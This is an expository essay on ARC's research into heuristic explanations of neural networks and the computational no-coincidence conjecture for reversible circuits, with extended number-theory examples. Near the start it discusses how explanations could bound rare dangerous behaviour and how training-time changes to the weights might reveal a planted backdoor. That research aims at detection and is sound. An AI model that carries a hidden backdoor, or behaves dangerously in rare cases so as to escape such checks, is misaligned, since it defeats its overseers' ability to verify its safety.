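In the circuit example, we knew that the output is always TRUE because we had checked every input. Nobody can check the interesting claims about a large network this way, such as the claim that it will never do something dangerous. When a reader asked where the statement to be explained would come from, Hilton suggested using sampling to establish a weaker claim, for example that the network does the dangerous thing less than once in a million inputs. One would then find the best explanation of that claim and see how unlikely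 it makes the dangerous behaviour. For the circuit, he expected the 23-bit explanation to remain the best one even if we only knew that the output is TRUE for at least 99% of inputs, and that explanation would show that the output is TRUE for all of them.

But which explanation has the lowest total depends on how many inputs we count. If we test the circuit on only ten inputs, the total is 10 bits with no explanation, about 5.2 bits if we point out the final OR gate, and 23 bits for the full explanation. The full explanation has a lower total than the OR gate explanation only when we count more than 53 inputs. A search that uses too few samples would therefore select the OR gate explanation, which predicts that a quarter of the remaining outputs will be FALSE.

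A low total is even weaker evidence that an explanation captures rare behaviour. Suppose a network does something dangerous once in a million inputs, and a sample of a million happens not to include it. An explanation that correctly gives the behaviour a probability of one in a million has 1.4 bits of surprise left over the whole sample. An explanation that rules it out has none, and needs no bits to describe the mechanism. If the behaviour does occur once in the sample, an explanation that gave it a probability of one in a trillion has about 40 bits of surprise, compared with about 21 for the correct one. Including a mechanism that takes 100 bits to describe would still increase the total. So minimising total surprise on ordinary inputs can produce an explanation that misses the behaviour that matters for safety.

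Hilton's second proposal was to explain the network's overall loss first, which should reward a rich account of how the network works, and then adapt this explanation to the rare behaviour using an objective that focuses on that behaviour. He said the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was considering objectives other than surprise accounting for this purpose. Later in 2024, ARC wrote that a good measure should demand quality only where it is relevant to the behaviour, because explaining everything a network does would probably be too hard. Explaining the network during training might also help, because planting a backdoor takes optimisation, and the resulting changes to the weights could reveal the backdoor even if it never appears in a sample.

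### Structure as compression

In a 2026 account, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) writes that ARC's best guess is to encode structure through certain kinds of compression. The ideas come from two measures, Kolmogorov complexity and sophistication. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string of bits x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, while a typical random string has no program much shorter than itself.

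The chance that a randomly chosen string can be shortened by c bits or more is at most 2⁻ᶜ, so compression measures surprise. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the number of bits saved as a statistic for testing whether a string was really chosen at random. Hilton's circuit has 15 gates and 30 wires into them, so it takes 45 bits to write down which gates are OR and which wires have a NOT gate. Given the explanation, we only need to write down one gate from each of the seven pairs and one wire from each of the 15 pairs, which takes 22 bits. The saving is 23 bits, the same as the surprise of the explanation.

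This works for any unusual property. If only one string in 2ᶜ has the property, we can identify such a string by describing the property and giving the string's position in the list of strings that have it. This saves c bits, minus the length of the description. Any strange behaviour of a network therefore means that its weights have a lower Kolmogorov complexity than random weights.

Kolmogorov complexity also reduces the reference-class problem. A string's complexity depends on the programming language, but for any two languages the difference is at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the string. This difference could be negligible for a network with billions of weights, but it could easily exceed the total of 23 bits in Hilton's example.

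On its own, however, Kolmogorov complexity doesn't separate structure from randomness. A random string has the highest complexity possible, although "it's random" describes everything important about it. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) traces the distinction to Kolmogorov himself, who proposed a measure for it in 1973. Later versions became known as *sophistication*. Informally, we look for a short program that describes a set of strings in which x is a typical member, so that only random-looking details are left to specify. The length of this program is the sophistication of x. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* writes the total length as

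Lₘ(x) = K(m) + lₘ(x),

where m is a model of the string, K(m) is the length of its description, and lₘ(x) is the number of bits needed to specify x once we know m. If the class of models is rich enough, the smallest total equals K(x), and the best model splits it into structure and randomness. In Hilton's circuit, the structure is the rule that one half negates the other and an OR gate joins them. The 22 remaining choices are random.

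This resembles total surprise except in its second term. In surprise accounting, that term measures how unexpected the network's behaviour still is. Here it counts the details of the network that the model leaves unspecified, and these may not need explaining.

The shortest description can also be useless in practice. AlphaZero learned several board games by playing against itself, and its large network plays them better than any human. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed completely determine the network's weights, so their Kolmogorov complexity is very low. But to use that description, we would have to repeat the training. An ARC researcher suggests that the right advice might be a series of programs, starting with the shortest and slowest and continuing with longer, faster ones.

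Both measures are impossible to compute in general, because there is no limit on how long a program may run. Versions that count only programs that finish within a time limit can be computed. Even then, a string has low Kolmogorov complexity if a short program can generate it quickly, even if nobody looking at the string could find its pattern. Finzi and colleagues instead limit the observer's computing power. Their measure, *epiplexity*, captures the structure that such an observer can learn from data. The output of a good pseudorandom number generator contains almost no structure of this kind, although a short program can produce all of it from a seed. In Conway's Game of Life, where simple rules update a grid of cells, an observer who can't simulate every step can instead learn how the recurring shapes move and interact. What counts as structure therefore depends on how much computing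 power we assume the observer has, which is another choice we have to make.

ARC's researcher calls many of these thoughts half-baked because ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. He writes that good examples in simple models of computation would be a big step forward, and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

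## Does every striking coincidence have a reason?

Searching for the explanation with the fewest bits makes sense only if an explanation exists. The Alignment Research Center writes that its confidence in its research plan is based partly on the belief that one always exists. Gowers (2023) stated this belief in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* as the *no-coincidence principle*: if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it.

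One of his main examples is π. A number is *normal* if every sequence of digits occurs in it as often as it would in a random string, so that each digit appears a tenth of the time, each pair a hundredth, and so on. Mathematicians are extremely confident that π is normal, but they can't even rule out that its digits are eventually all 0s and 1s. Gowers argues that if π were not normal, there would have to be a reason for the bias, and that almost every reason he can imagine would make the bias obvious within the first million digits. People have computed 62.8 trillion digits and found no bias.

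The digits of π are fixed, but Gowers argues that we can still call a fact about them unlikely by treating it as one of a large class of similar facts. As an example of a fixed fact, he took five digits from the middle of 2¹²⁰⁰ and added them to 1,000,000, which gave 1,006,441. About 7% of the numbers in that range are prime, and this one turned out to be prime. That is mildly surprising, but nobody would look for a reason. On his account, a mathematician who calls the normality of π almost certain is judging that there is almost certainly no reason for π not to be normal.

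### Reasons that are not proofs

Gowers does not require these reasons to be rigorous. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, ARC would expect someone to be able to explain the excess, but not necessarily to prove it.

John Conway's work on unsettleable arithmetical problems, which ARC recommends, shows why the difference matters. Conway called a statement *probvious* if it has a convincing heuristic argument, even if it has no proof. One of his examples concerns whether a sequence that starts at 8 ever returns to 8. Each step turns 2k into 3k, 4k + 1 into 3k + 1, and 4k − 1 into 3k − 1, so the sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 20, 30, 45, 34, 51.

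The rule multiplies even numbers by 3/2 and odd numbers by about 3/4. If even and odd numbers turn up equally often and without a pattern, the sequence typically grows by about 6% per step, and the chance of falling from a large number N back to 8 is at most about 8/N. Once the sequence has passed a trillion, the chance of a return is less than one in a hundred billion. Nobody has proved that the sequence never returns to 8, and Conway suspected that no proof exists, but this estimate is a good reason to expect that it never does.

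Christiano and colleagues made a stronger conjecture in an appendix to their 2022 paper: every true mathematical sentence has a deductive heuristic argument for its plausibility. Gowers applies his principle only to natural statements, while this conjecture also covers artificial ones. The argument must also be deductive, so it can't extrapolate from observed cases. But it only has to make the sentence plausible. For example, if the trillionth digit of π is even, it is enough to argue that half of all digits are even. The conjecture is therefore only demanding for truths that look very unlikely at first.

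### An explanation that came before the proof

ARC's example of an apparent coincidence with a known reason is *Chebyshev's bias*. Every odd prime leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4, and in the long run the two kinds are equally common. But in 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that the primes with remainder 3 seem to stay ahead in the count. The counts below come from Granville and Martin's *Prime Number Races*.

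| Primes up to | Remainder 3 | Remainder 1 | Lead | √x/ln x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 87 | 80 | 7 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 619 | 609 | 10 | 11 |
| 50,000 | 2,583 | 2,549 | 34 | 21 |
| 100,000 | 4,808 | 4,783 | 25 | 27 |

The remainder-1 primes first take the lead at 26,861 and lose it almost immediately. They don't get ahead again until 616,841.

The size of the lead is not surprising, because if a coin flip decided each prime's remainder, a typical lead among the primes up to 100,000 would be about 98. The same side staying ahead is more surprising. With coin flips, the chance that the remainder-3 primes would never fall behind before 26,861 is about 1.5%. Similar biases appear for other divisors. For example, primes ending in 3 or 7 are usually ahead of primes ending in 1 or 9.

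The reason has to do with the squares of primes. Bernhard Riemann's 1859 method for counting primes estimates the number of primes plus half the number of squares of primes, a third of the number of cubes, and so on. This combined total divides evenly between the two remainders. But the square of any odd prime leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, so all the squares count towards remainder 1, which must then have fewer primes to make the totals equal. The expected shortfall is half the number of primes up to √x, or about √x/ln x, as in the last column of the table. The same reasoning works for last digits, because the square of a prime other than 2 and 5 always ends in 1 or 9.

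This is a heuristic argument in ARC's sense. The proof took much longer. In 1914 John Littlewood proved that the lead switches infinitely often. In 1994 Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak calculated that the remainder-3 primes are ahead 99.59% of the time. They weighted each x by 1/x because the unweighted share does not approach a limit.

Their theorem depended on two unproved assumptions. The first, the *generalized Riemann hypothesis*, concerns the zeros of functions called Dirichlet L-functions. If it holds, the lead divided by √x/ln x is approximately 1 plus a sum of waves, one for each zero, and the zero's height sets the wave's frequency. The second, *linear independence*, is that no combination of these heights with rational coefficients, not all zero, adds up to zero. The remainder-1 primes lead only when the waves add up to less than −1. The largest wave reaches about 0.33, so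 several have to be negative at once. Linear independence makes the waves behave as if their timings were unrelated, so we can calculate how often this happens.

Granville and Martin thought that neither assumption was likely to be proved soon. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and of the generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions, which he found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. He published it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein, who proved the 1994 theorem with Sarnak, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he checked the proof himself and found no errors.

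Part of Chebyshev's observation therefore no longer depends on any assumption. Hayani (2025), in *Chebyshev's bias without linear independence*, had shown that if each prime p counts as 1/√p instead of 1, the generalized Riemann hypothesis is enough to prove that the remainder-3 primes lead for 100% of all x, meaning that the share of exceptions shrinks to zero. Hayani's estimates also imply that the lead in the ordinary count, divided by √x/ln x, averages exactly 1 on the logarithmic scale.

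The figure of 99.59% still depends on linear independence, which *The centre of mass of the primes and a reflection of Chebyshev's bias* (2026) also assumes. Linear independence is itself an unproved claim that there is no hidden structure, this time among the zeros, and such a claim can be false. *Ties in Function Field Prime Races* (2026) describes a parallel theory in which polynomials replace whole numbers and each L-function has only finitely many zeros. In that setting, Byungchul Cha found cases where the counterpart of linear independence fails, and others where the bias points the opposite way.

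### Counting the chances

A reader of ARC's post on the principle objected that mathematics contains infinitely many facts, so some remarkable ones should be true by luck. The reader thought luck was a stronger force than our ability to find explanations. ARC answers by comparing how unlikely a fact is with how many bits it takes to state. There are 2ⁿ statements of n bits, so if each had a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, we should expect about one of them to be true by chance. ARC therefore expects a reason only when the probability is far below 2⁻ⁿ. In its example, specifying a possibility takes 10 bits and each has a 1% chance, so about ten of the 1,024 possibilities should occur without a reason.

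If 11% of the first million digits of π were 3s, this criterion would rule out luck. The chance of that happening with random digits is about 2⁻⁷⁸⁰, while typing out "11% of the first million digits of pi are 3s" takes 44 characters, or 352 bits at the usual 8 bits each. Even at this length, the description is hundreds of bits too short for the fact to be luck. π does actually have six 9s in a row, beginning at the 762nd decimal place. The chance of a run of six 9s starting that early is about one in 1,500, or roughly 10 bits. It takes more than 10 bits to say which digit repeats, how many times and how early, so by this criterion the run could be luck. Gowers found it surprising, but not surprising enough to need an explanation.

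Another of his examples is a borderline case. The number e^(π√163) equals 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…, so it misses a whole number by less than a trillionth. The chance of being that close is about 2⁻³⁹. If we write the formula with 16 symbols (the ten digits, e, π and four operations), it takes eight symbols, or 32 bits. That leaves only 7 bits of surprise, or about one chance in 150. Yet the near miss has a reason, because the number is the sum of a series that begins 640,320³ + 744 and whose later terms are all tiny. Replacing 163 with 67 or 43 gives 147,197,952,743.9999987 and 884,736,743.9998 for the same reason. So a coincidence can have a reason even if it falls short of the criterion for when one must exist.

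ARC's answer to the objection about luck works if the probabilities themselves are reasonable and must fall below 2⁻ⁿ by a margin that grows with n. A fixed margin isn't enough. With a margin of 20 bits, for example, we should expect about one lucky exception per million lengths, and there are infinitely many lengths. If we instead require a probability below 2⁻²ⁿ, the expected number of lucky exceptions among all statements of 30 bits or more is less than two billionths.

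### Arbitrary programs and long proofs

Another reader thought ARC relied too heavily on well-behaved examples like π. Mathematicians choose to study unusually orderly things, but most things that can be defined are arbitrary. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if the only way to find out what it does is to run it step by step. The reader argued that most true statements are about processes like this, and that they have no shorter explanation than "we checked it and it's true".

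ARC can accept nearly all of this, because a truth without an explanation is a problem for the principle only if it is also very unlikely. An irreducible process usually produces one of many equally unremarkable results. For example, a hash function like SHA-256 is supposed to have no shortcuts, but if its output for the input "1" were 256 zeros, we would suspect a design flaw rather than luck. For irreducibility to refute the principle, such processes would have to produce striking results more often than chance predicts, and Wolfram's idea doesn't imply that they do.

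The reader's other examples were Turing machines, which are very simple formal models of a computer. Some run for a long time and then stop, apparently for no reason. Of the five-state machines that stop, the longest-running takes 47,176,870 steps from a blank tape, which looks extraordinary for such a tiny program. It effectively repeats a short calculation. Starting from 0, it divides the current number by 3, stops if the remainder is 2, and otherwise moves on to a number about 5/3 as large. It stops at the fifteenth number, 12,284. If the remainders are random, the chance of getting through the first 14 numbers is (2/3)¹⁴, or about one in 290. There are about 17 trillion five-state machines, so some of them should last this long by chance.

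This example supports ARC, but it also shows that the criterion needs a default probability. The 47 million steps stopped being surprising only after someone worked out what the machine does. Before that, we would have had to guess the chance that a machine still running after a million steps would stop in the next 46 million, and there is no agreed rule for this. The reader also pointed out that no program can decide in general whether a machine ever stops, so no general test can separate orderly processes from arbitrary ones. ARC doesn't need that test, since it counts the length of the statement instead of judging whether the process is orderly. But choosing the default probability is the unsolved problem of the heuristic estimator.

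The third objection uses Kurt Gödel's *speed-up theorem*, which implies that some short statements have proofs, but only astronomically long ones. The reader combined this with patterns that hold for a very long time before breaking. For example, the formula Li(x) overestimates the number of primes up to x for every x that anyone has checked, but is expected to first fail to do so near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶. The reader thought it would be an enormous coincidence if every pattern of this kind had a short proof.

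The squares of primes again give a short explanation for the long-lasting pattern in the example. They keep Li(x) above the number of primes up to x except about 0.000026% of the time, according to Rubinstein and Sarnak's calculation. ARC's general reply is that a reason doesn't have to be a proof, so the length of the shortest proof doesn't settle whether a pattern has a reason. The reader answered that any formal system of heuristic arguments will have the same kind of limit.

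We can test this with a sentence like those Gödel used: "This sentence has no proof shorter than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols." If it had such a proof, it would be false, and the system would have proved a falsehood. So if we trust the system, the sentence must be true. The system can also prove it by checking every shorter string, but that proof is far too long to write out. Still, our argument about the system, made from outside it, is a short reason to believe the sentence.

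Now suppose the sentence is instead "This estimator finds no argument shorter than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols that makes this sentence plausible." If the estimator accepts a short argument, the sentence is false, which is allowed because a heuristic estimator may find some false sentences plausible. If it accepts none, the sentence is true. So the reader is right that there is a limit, because an estimator that accepts a short argument for every true sentence must sometimes be wrong about sentences like this one. But this doesn't refute Gowers's principle, because nothing about the sentence makes its truth an outrageous coincidence.

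### How the principle differs from induction

Another reader asked whether the principle was just induction, the assumption that patterns seen so far will continue. ARC replied with a hypothetical case in which 11% of the first million digits of π are 3s. By induction, we would expect about 11% of the next million to be 3s too. Under the no-coincidence principle, we would only expect the excess to have a reason, and once we found that reason, it might imply that the excess would stop. If the excess went on forever for no reason, induction would have given the right prediction and the principle would be false.

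The first twelve decimal places of e^(π√163) are all 9s, and someone who had calculated only those could reasonably conclude that the 9s go on forever. The series that explains these 9s also shows that the thirteenth digit is not a 9.

It can also be unclear which pattern induction should continue. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and computers have confirmed it up to 4 × 10¹⁸. Gowers proposes a rival conjecture in which the only exceptions are the powers of 2^1,000,000,000. Every case checked so far fits both, because the exceptions are far too large to check. But if Goldbach's conjecture were false, then for some large even number, none of the many pairs of numbers adding up to it would consist of two primes, which would be a miracle. The rival conjecture is false if the primes behave as usual.

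According to Gowers, the philosopher Alan Baker concluded that checking Goldbach's conjecture case by case should add little to our confidence in it, because the numbers anyone can check are minuscule compared with almost all others. Tables of how many ways each even number can be written as a sum of two primes give stronger evidence, because the counts closely match what we would expect if the primes were random apart from their known divisibility patterns. A counterexample would need a reason for this agreement to break down completely at some very large number, and nobody can imagine what it would be.

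### Can a coincidence simply be true?

Philosophers and mathematicians disagree about whether mathematics contains facts that are true for no reason. The mathematician Philip Davis came close to Gowers's principle in 1981, when he suggested that if a coincidence exists, so does an explanation. A standard example is that the thirteenth digits of π and e are both 9, counting the digit before the decimal point. We can calculate each digit, but the two calculations are unrelated. The philosopher Marc Lange counts a fact like this as a mathematical coincidence because its parts have no common explanation.

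Both views can be right if the principle applies only to outrageous coincidences. Two digits agree by chance one time in ten, so ARC's criterion doesn't require a reason when they do. Baker has argued that general truths can be accidental too, when any proof of them has to split into unrelated cases. Goldbach's conjecture might be true in this way, with no common reason why every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. That would not violate the principle either, because if the primes are distributed as they seem to be, we should expect the conjecture to be true. Gowers credits the mathematician Don Zagier with the related observation that many problems in number theory are hard precisely because solving them means proving that something entirely expected happens.

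The disagreement is therefore about whether a truth can be both wildly improbable and unexplained. Gowers offers no argument that it can't. He says he finds the principle mysterious, and that the coherence of mathematics seems to need an explanation. The main evidence for the principle is that mathematicians have usually found a reason when they looked for one, as they did for Chebyshev's bias. But this argument is inductive and relies on cases that mathematicians chose to study.

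It is also hard to see what would count as a counterexample. ARC accepts that individual heuristic arguments can be wrong, but holds that a more sophisticated argument can always explain why one failed. To refute this, someone would have to find a very unlikely fact and show that no reason for it exists. A long, unsuccessful search for a reason wouldn't show that. ARC found that other researchers were divided on the informal principle and that it was hard to argue about, which is partly why ARC restated it as a precise claim about circuits.

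## Can the principle be stated as a precise claim about circuits?

ARC worked out a precise version of Gowers's principle in 2023, more than a year before publishing it. ARC's version concerns one kind of circuit and one very unlikely property. It defines a "reason" for the property as a string of advice that an efficient program accepts.

### The conjecture

In a *reversible circuit*, every gate turns different inputs into different outputs. A NOT gate does this, but an AND gate doesn't, because it gives 0 for three of its four possible inputs. The whole circuit therefore maps inputs to outputs one to one, has as many output wires as input wires, and can be run backwards. Mathematicians call such a map a *permutation*.

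ARC's circuits have 3n wires. A circuit C has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output also ending in n zeros. With n = 1, for example, the circuit has three wires, and P means that every input ending in 0 gives an output ending in 1.

The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* states that there is a verifier V, a program that reads a reversible circuit C and an advice string π, runs in polynomial time, and meets two conditions:

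- For every circuit C with property P, there is an advice string π, of length polynomial in the size of C, such that V accepts C and π.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, V accepts no advice string at all.

"Polynomial" means that the time or length grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size, such as its square or cube. ARC suspects that the advice need not be much longer than the circuit. It suggests defining a random circuit as one with n² layers. Each layer randomly divides the 3n wires into n groups of three, and each group goes through a gate chosen uniformly from the 8! = 40,320 one-to-one maps on three bits.

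The advice can be as simple as the position of one wire. Suppose that every gate on one of the last n wires either always leaves that wire's bit unchanged or always flips it, and that the number of flips is odd. A 0 that enters on this wire leaves as a 1, so the circuit has property P. Given the wire's position, V can check the gates on it one by one.

This advice amounts to a proof, but V also has to accept circuits that may have no short proof. ARC gives the example of a circuit that leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Only 2ⁿ settings of those 2n bits end in n zeros, and each produces an output ending in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The chance that none of them does is (1 − 2⁻ⁿ) to the power 2ⁿ, or about 1/e (37%). If V accepts these circuits whenever the advice shows that the first n bits don't change, it will be wrong about the other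 63%. The second condition allows these errors because very few random circuits leave n bits unchanged.

### How unlikely is the property?

ARC estimates the chance of P by treating a random circuit as a completely random permutation. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each output ends in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If we treat these events as independent, the chance that none of them happens is

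(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10, this is e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

The true share of circuits with P is much higher, because some circuits have it for a reason. The simplest example is a circuit that flips every bit. A circuit also has P if every layer keeps or flips the bit on the same one of the last n wires, regardless of the other bits, and the number of flips is odd. Of the 40,320 possible gates, one in 35 keeps or flips a given bit regardless of the other two. With n = 10 there are 100 layers, so the chance that a random circuit has P for this reason is about 10⁻¹⁵⁴, which is about 10²⁹¹ times the chance of having it by luck.

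By ARC's criterion from the previous section, a fact needs a reason if its probability is far less than 2 to the minus the number of bits it takes to state it. Hilton says ARC chose P so that no circuit should have it by chance. This holds only when n is large enough. For n = 10, it takes about 21,000 bits to specify one of ARC's circuits, while P carries only about 1,500 bits of surprise, so we should expect many circuits to have P by chance. For n = 16, the circuit takes about 92,700 bits and the surprise is about 94,500. Beyond that, the surprise roughly doubles each time n increases by one, while the length of the description grows much more slowly.

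Circuits that have P by luck don't contradict the conjecture. When n is small, V can test every relevant input. For larger n, a circuit could have P by luck only if it took on the order of 2ⁿ bits to describe. Testing all 2²ⁿ relevant inputs then takes polynomial time in the size of the circuit, so V doesn't need an explanation in either case.

A reader asked ARC why a circuit picked at random from those with property P should have a short explanation. Neyman replied that in ARC's experiments with small reversible circuits, the structure behind P was obvious at a glance. This is weak evidence about large circuits, which can have far more complicated structure. For large circuits, Neyman relies on the same intuition as Gowers.

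### Do random reversible circuits behave like random permutations?

The estimate of e^(−2ⁿ) is a heuristic argument, and mathematicians have proved only part of what it assumes. A random circuit is approximately *k-wise independent* if its outputs on any k different inputs look almost exactly like k different random strings. Gowers proved in 1996 that random reversible circuits reach this for any k if they have enough gates, and later work has reduced the number needed. *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* (Gay, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that if gates connect only neighbouring wires on a line of n wires, a depth of about n times k², up to logarithmic factors, is enough to reach it with error 2⁻ⁿᵏ. *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (2025) restates a bound for circuits whose gates can act on any wires, in which the number of gates needed is roughly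 proportional to k, to the number of wires and to the logarithm of the accuracy.

Pairwise independence is enough to show that P is rare. A circuit has P when none of the 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros has an output that also ends in n zeros. On average, 2ⁿ of these inputs do. Gay and colleagues' result gives pairwise independence up to an error of 2⁻⁶ⁿ for 3n wires, so the variance of this number is also at most about 2ⁿ. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that the number is zero is at most the variance divided by the square of the average, which is about 2⁻ⁿ. For n = 100, fewer than one circuit in 10³⁰ has P. ARC had guessed that the share was exponentially small but had not worked it out. Hilton said that ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if P turned out to be common.

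The stronger claim is that random reversible circuits are *pseudorandom permutations*, meaning that no polynomial-time program that chooses inputs and sees the outputs can tell such a circuit from a truly random permutation. Gowers conjectured this too. Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba (2026), in *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes*, describe the conjecture as still wide open. A proof would establish that P ≠ NP.

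In 2004 Hoory, Magen, Myers and Rackoff proposed a shortcut, conjecturing that 4-wise independence is enough for pseudorandomness if the permutation is built up from simple local steps. Dujmovic, Pelecanos and Tessaro refuted a common form of the conjecture in 2025, and their counterexamples cover k-wise independence for any fixed k. Dujmovic and colleagues then refuted the quantum version. The counterexamples use specially designed steps, so they don't show that circuits of uniformly random gates are distinguishable from random permutations. But they do show that the proven statistical results aren't enough to settle whether such circuits are distinguishable.

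Pseudorandomness also concerns programs that are given only a circuit's inputs and outputs, whereas V reads the circuit itself. In *Towards general-purpose program obfuscation via local mixing*, Canetti, Chamon and colleagues argue that it is plausible to assume that random reversible circuits look random even to someone who can see the gates. This assumption would be hard to test.

The choice of gates also matters. A *Toffoli gate* flips one bit if two other bits are both 1, and otherwise does nothing. A circuit built only from Toffoli gates maps the all-zero input to the all-zero output, so it can never have property P. The conjecture would then be trivially true, because V could reject everything. Gay and colleagues avoid this problem because their gates flip a bit according to any function of two other bits, including functions that equal 1 when both bits are 0. ARC's 40,320 gates also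 include many that change the all-zero input.

Gates on only two wires would be too simple. Gay and colleagues note that circuits of such gates can produce only *affine* permutations, in which each output bit is the sum of some input bits, possibly flipped. A program can quickly decide whether such a circuit has P, without advice, by checking whether a set of linear equations has a solution.

### Versions that ARC rejected

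Before turning to circuits, ARC tried the idea on counting triangles. There are three groups of n points, and each pair of points from different groups is linked with probability about 1/√n. A triangle is three linked points, one from each group. Of the n³ possible triangles, the expected number that appear is about n^1.5, with a standard deviation of order n^0.75. For n = 10,000, that means about a million triangles, with a standard deviation of about two thousand.

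ARC counted a network as an outrageous coincidence if its number of triangles exceeded n^1.75 by a small extra power of n. This is so many standard deviations above the average that, if triangle counts followed a normal distribution, we would expect none of the 2^(3n²) possible networks to reach it. The verifier had to run in time proportional to the number of links, because with more time it could just count the triangles.

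This version of the conjecture is true. The links between each pair of groups can be written as a table of 0s and 1s, with the table's average subtracted from every entry. If the links are spread evenly over the points, which V can check directly, the excess of triangles comes from multiplying the three tables together. This excess is at most the largest factor by which the first table can stretch a vector, times the overall sizes of the other two tables. In a random network these three numbers are about n^0.25, n^0.75 and n^0.75, which multiply to n^1.75. A network with more triangles than that must either have too many links or have a table that stretches some vector unusually far. The advice only has to specify the vector, and V can check it with one multiplication.

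Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to polygons with more sides and to permanents. ARC concluded that these settings were too simple to produce an interesting principle and moved on to circuits.

The first version for circuits used ordinary Boolean circuits with n inputs and one output, and the coincidence was that the output is always 1. Neyman had described a similar idea in his 2024 thesis, where he suggested that circuits that always output 1 should have short deductive arguments explaining this, and most other circuits should not. ARC found two problems with this version. First, the property may not be surprising. Once two inputs produce the same values on every wire of one layer, they do so in all later layers, so most random circuits with many layers end up giving the same output for every input. Even among the small circuits that Hilton used to illustrate surprise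 accounting, about one in twenty always outputs TRUE. Second, V could run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if it output 1 each time, without needing any advice.

ARC's next version used circuits with 2n inputs and n outputs, and the coincidence was that the output is never all zeros. This solves the second problem, because when n is large, sampling will practically never find an input that gives all zeros. The first problem remains, but reversible circuits solve it, because two different inputs can never end up with the same values on every wire. Canetti and colleagues expect random reversible circuits to become more random as gates are added, and they see no sign of this in the usual kinds of random Boolean circuit.

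ARC is not committed to the present wording either. It says a clever sampling method might make this version trivially true as well, in which case it would revise the conjecture. ARC thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than false for one.

### Why 99% and not 100%?

A problem is in the class *NP* if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a program can check efficiently. One example is deciding whether a Boolean circuit with one output is *satisfiable*, meaning that it outputs 1 for at least one input. Any such input is a certificate. A problem is in *coNP* if every "no" answer has such a certificate. Deciding whether a circuit is unsatisfiable is in coNP, because any input that gives 1 certifies a "no" answer. But nobody knows a general way to give short certificates that circuits are unsatisfiable, and most computer scientists believe that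 there is none, which would mean that NP ≠ coNP.

Whether a reversible circuit has property P is also in coNP, because one input that violates P shows that the circuit doesn't have it. It is among the hardest problems in coNP, and ARC shows this by translating the satisfiability problem into it. Given any circuit C with n inputs and one output, we build a reversible circuit C′ whose 3n input bits form three blocks x, y and z of n bits each:

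- If C(x) = 1, then C′ outputs (x, y, z) unchanged.
- If C(x) = 0, then C′ outputs x and y unchanged and flips every bit of z.

An input to C′ that ends in n zeros has z = 00…0. If C(x) = 1, the output also ends in n zeros, which violates P. If C(x) = 0, the output ends in n ones. So C′ has property P exactly when C(x) = 0 for every x, that is, when C is *unsatisfiable*. ARC mistakenly writes "satisfiable" here in its footnote, but its conclusion that the problem is coNP-hard is correct. Jordan (2013) had proved a related result in *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete*, showing that for the usual reversible gates, deciding whether two circuits give the same output for every input is as hard as any problem in coNP.

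Now suppose that V made no mistakes, so that it accepted advice only for circuits with property P. The advice would then be a short certificate for P. Every problem in coNP can be translated into a question about P, so all of them would have short certificates, and NP would equal coNP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, a V that makes no mistakes exists. If the conjecture said 100% of the circuits without P instead of 99%, it would therefore be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC believes is false.

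With 99%, V has much more freedom. It still has to accept C′ for every unsatisfiable C, but it may also accept C′ for every satisfiable C, because C′ leaves 2n of its wires unchanged and almost no random circuit does that. More generally, ARC says that V only has to detect any non-random structure that could lead to P. It could start by accepting every circuit in which the proportions of the different gates are far from what chance would produce.

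This difference also answers an argument against the no-coincidence principle. In *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons*, DeDeo (2024) considers a version in which every outrageous coincidence has a reasonably efficient proof. If NP ≠ coNP, many true logical formulas have no short proofs, and no choice of axioms removes them all. DeDeo finds it strange that mathematicians so often encounter truths that have short proofs. He suggests that either some truths have good reasons but no efficient proofs, or the principle is a useful rule of thumb that is false in general.

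ARC takes the first option, since its advice doesn't have to be a proof. Many true statements have no known short proof but still aren't coincidences. For example, if 600 random conditions on 100 bits each rule out one of the eight settings of three bits, the expected number of ways to satisfy them all is 2¹⁰⁰ × (7/8)⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.00002. This calculation is reason enough to believe that the conditions almost certainly can't all be satisfied, even though a proof may be very long. NP = coNP would require a short proof in every such case, while ARC's conjecture requires only that V accept some advice.

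### Could anyone prove or refute it?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture. A refutation would be a major result because it would also prove that NP ≠ coNP, and therefore that P ≠ NP. If NP = coNP, some verifier V would accept exactly the circuits with property P, and it would satisfy the conjecture because property P is so rare among random circuits. Glauber De Bona, who points this out in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, is inclined to think that the conjecture is false but expects this to be hard to prove.

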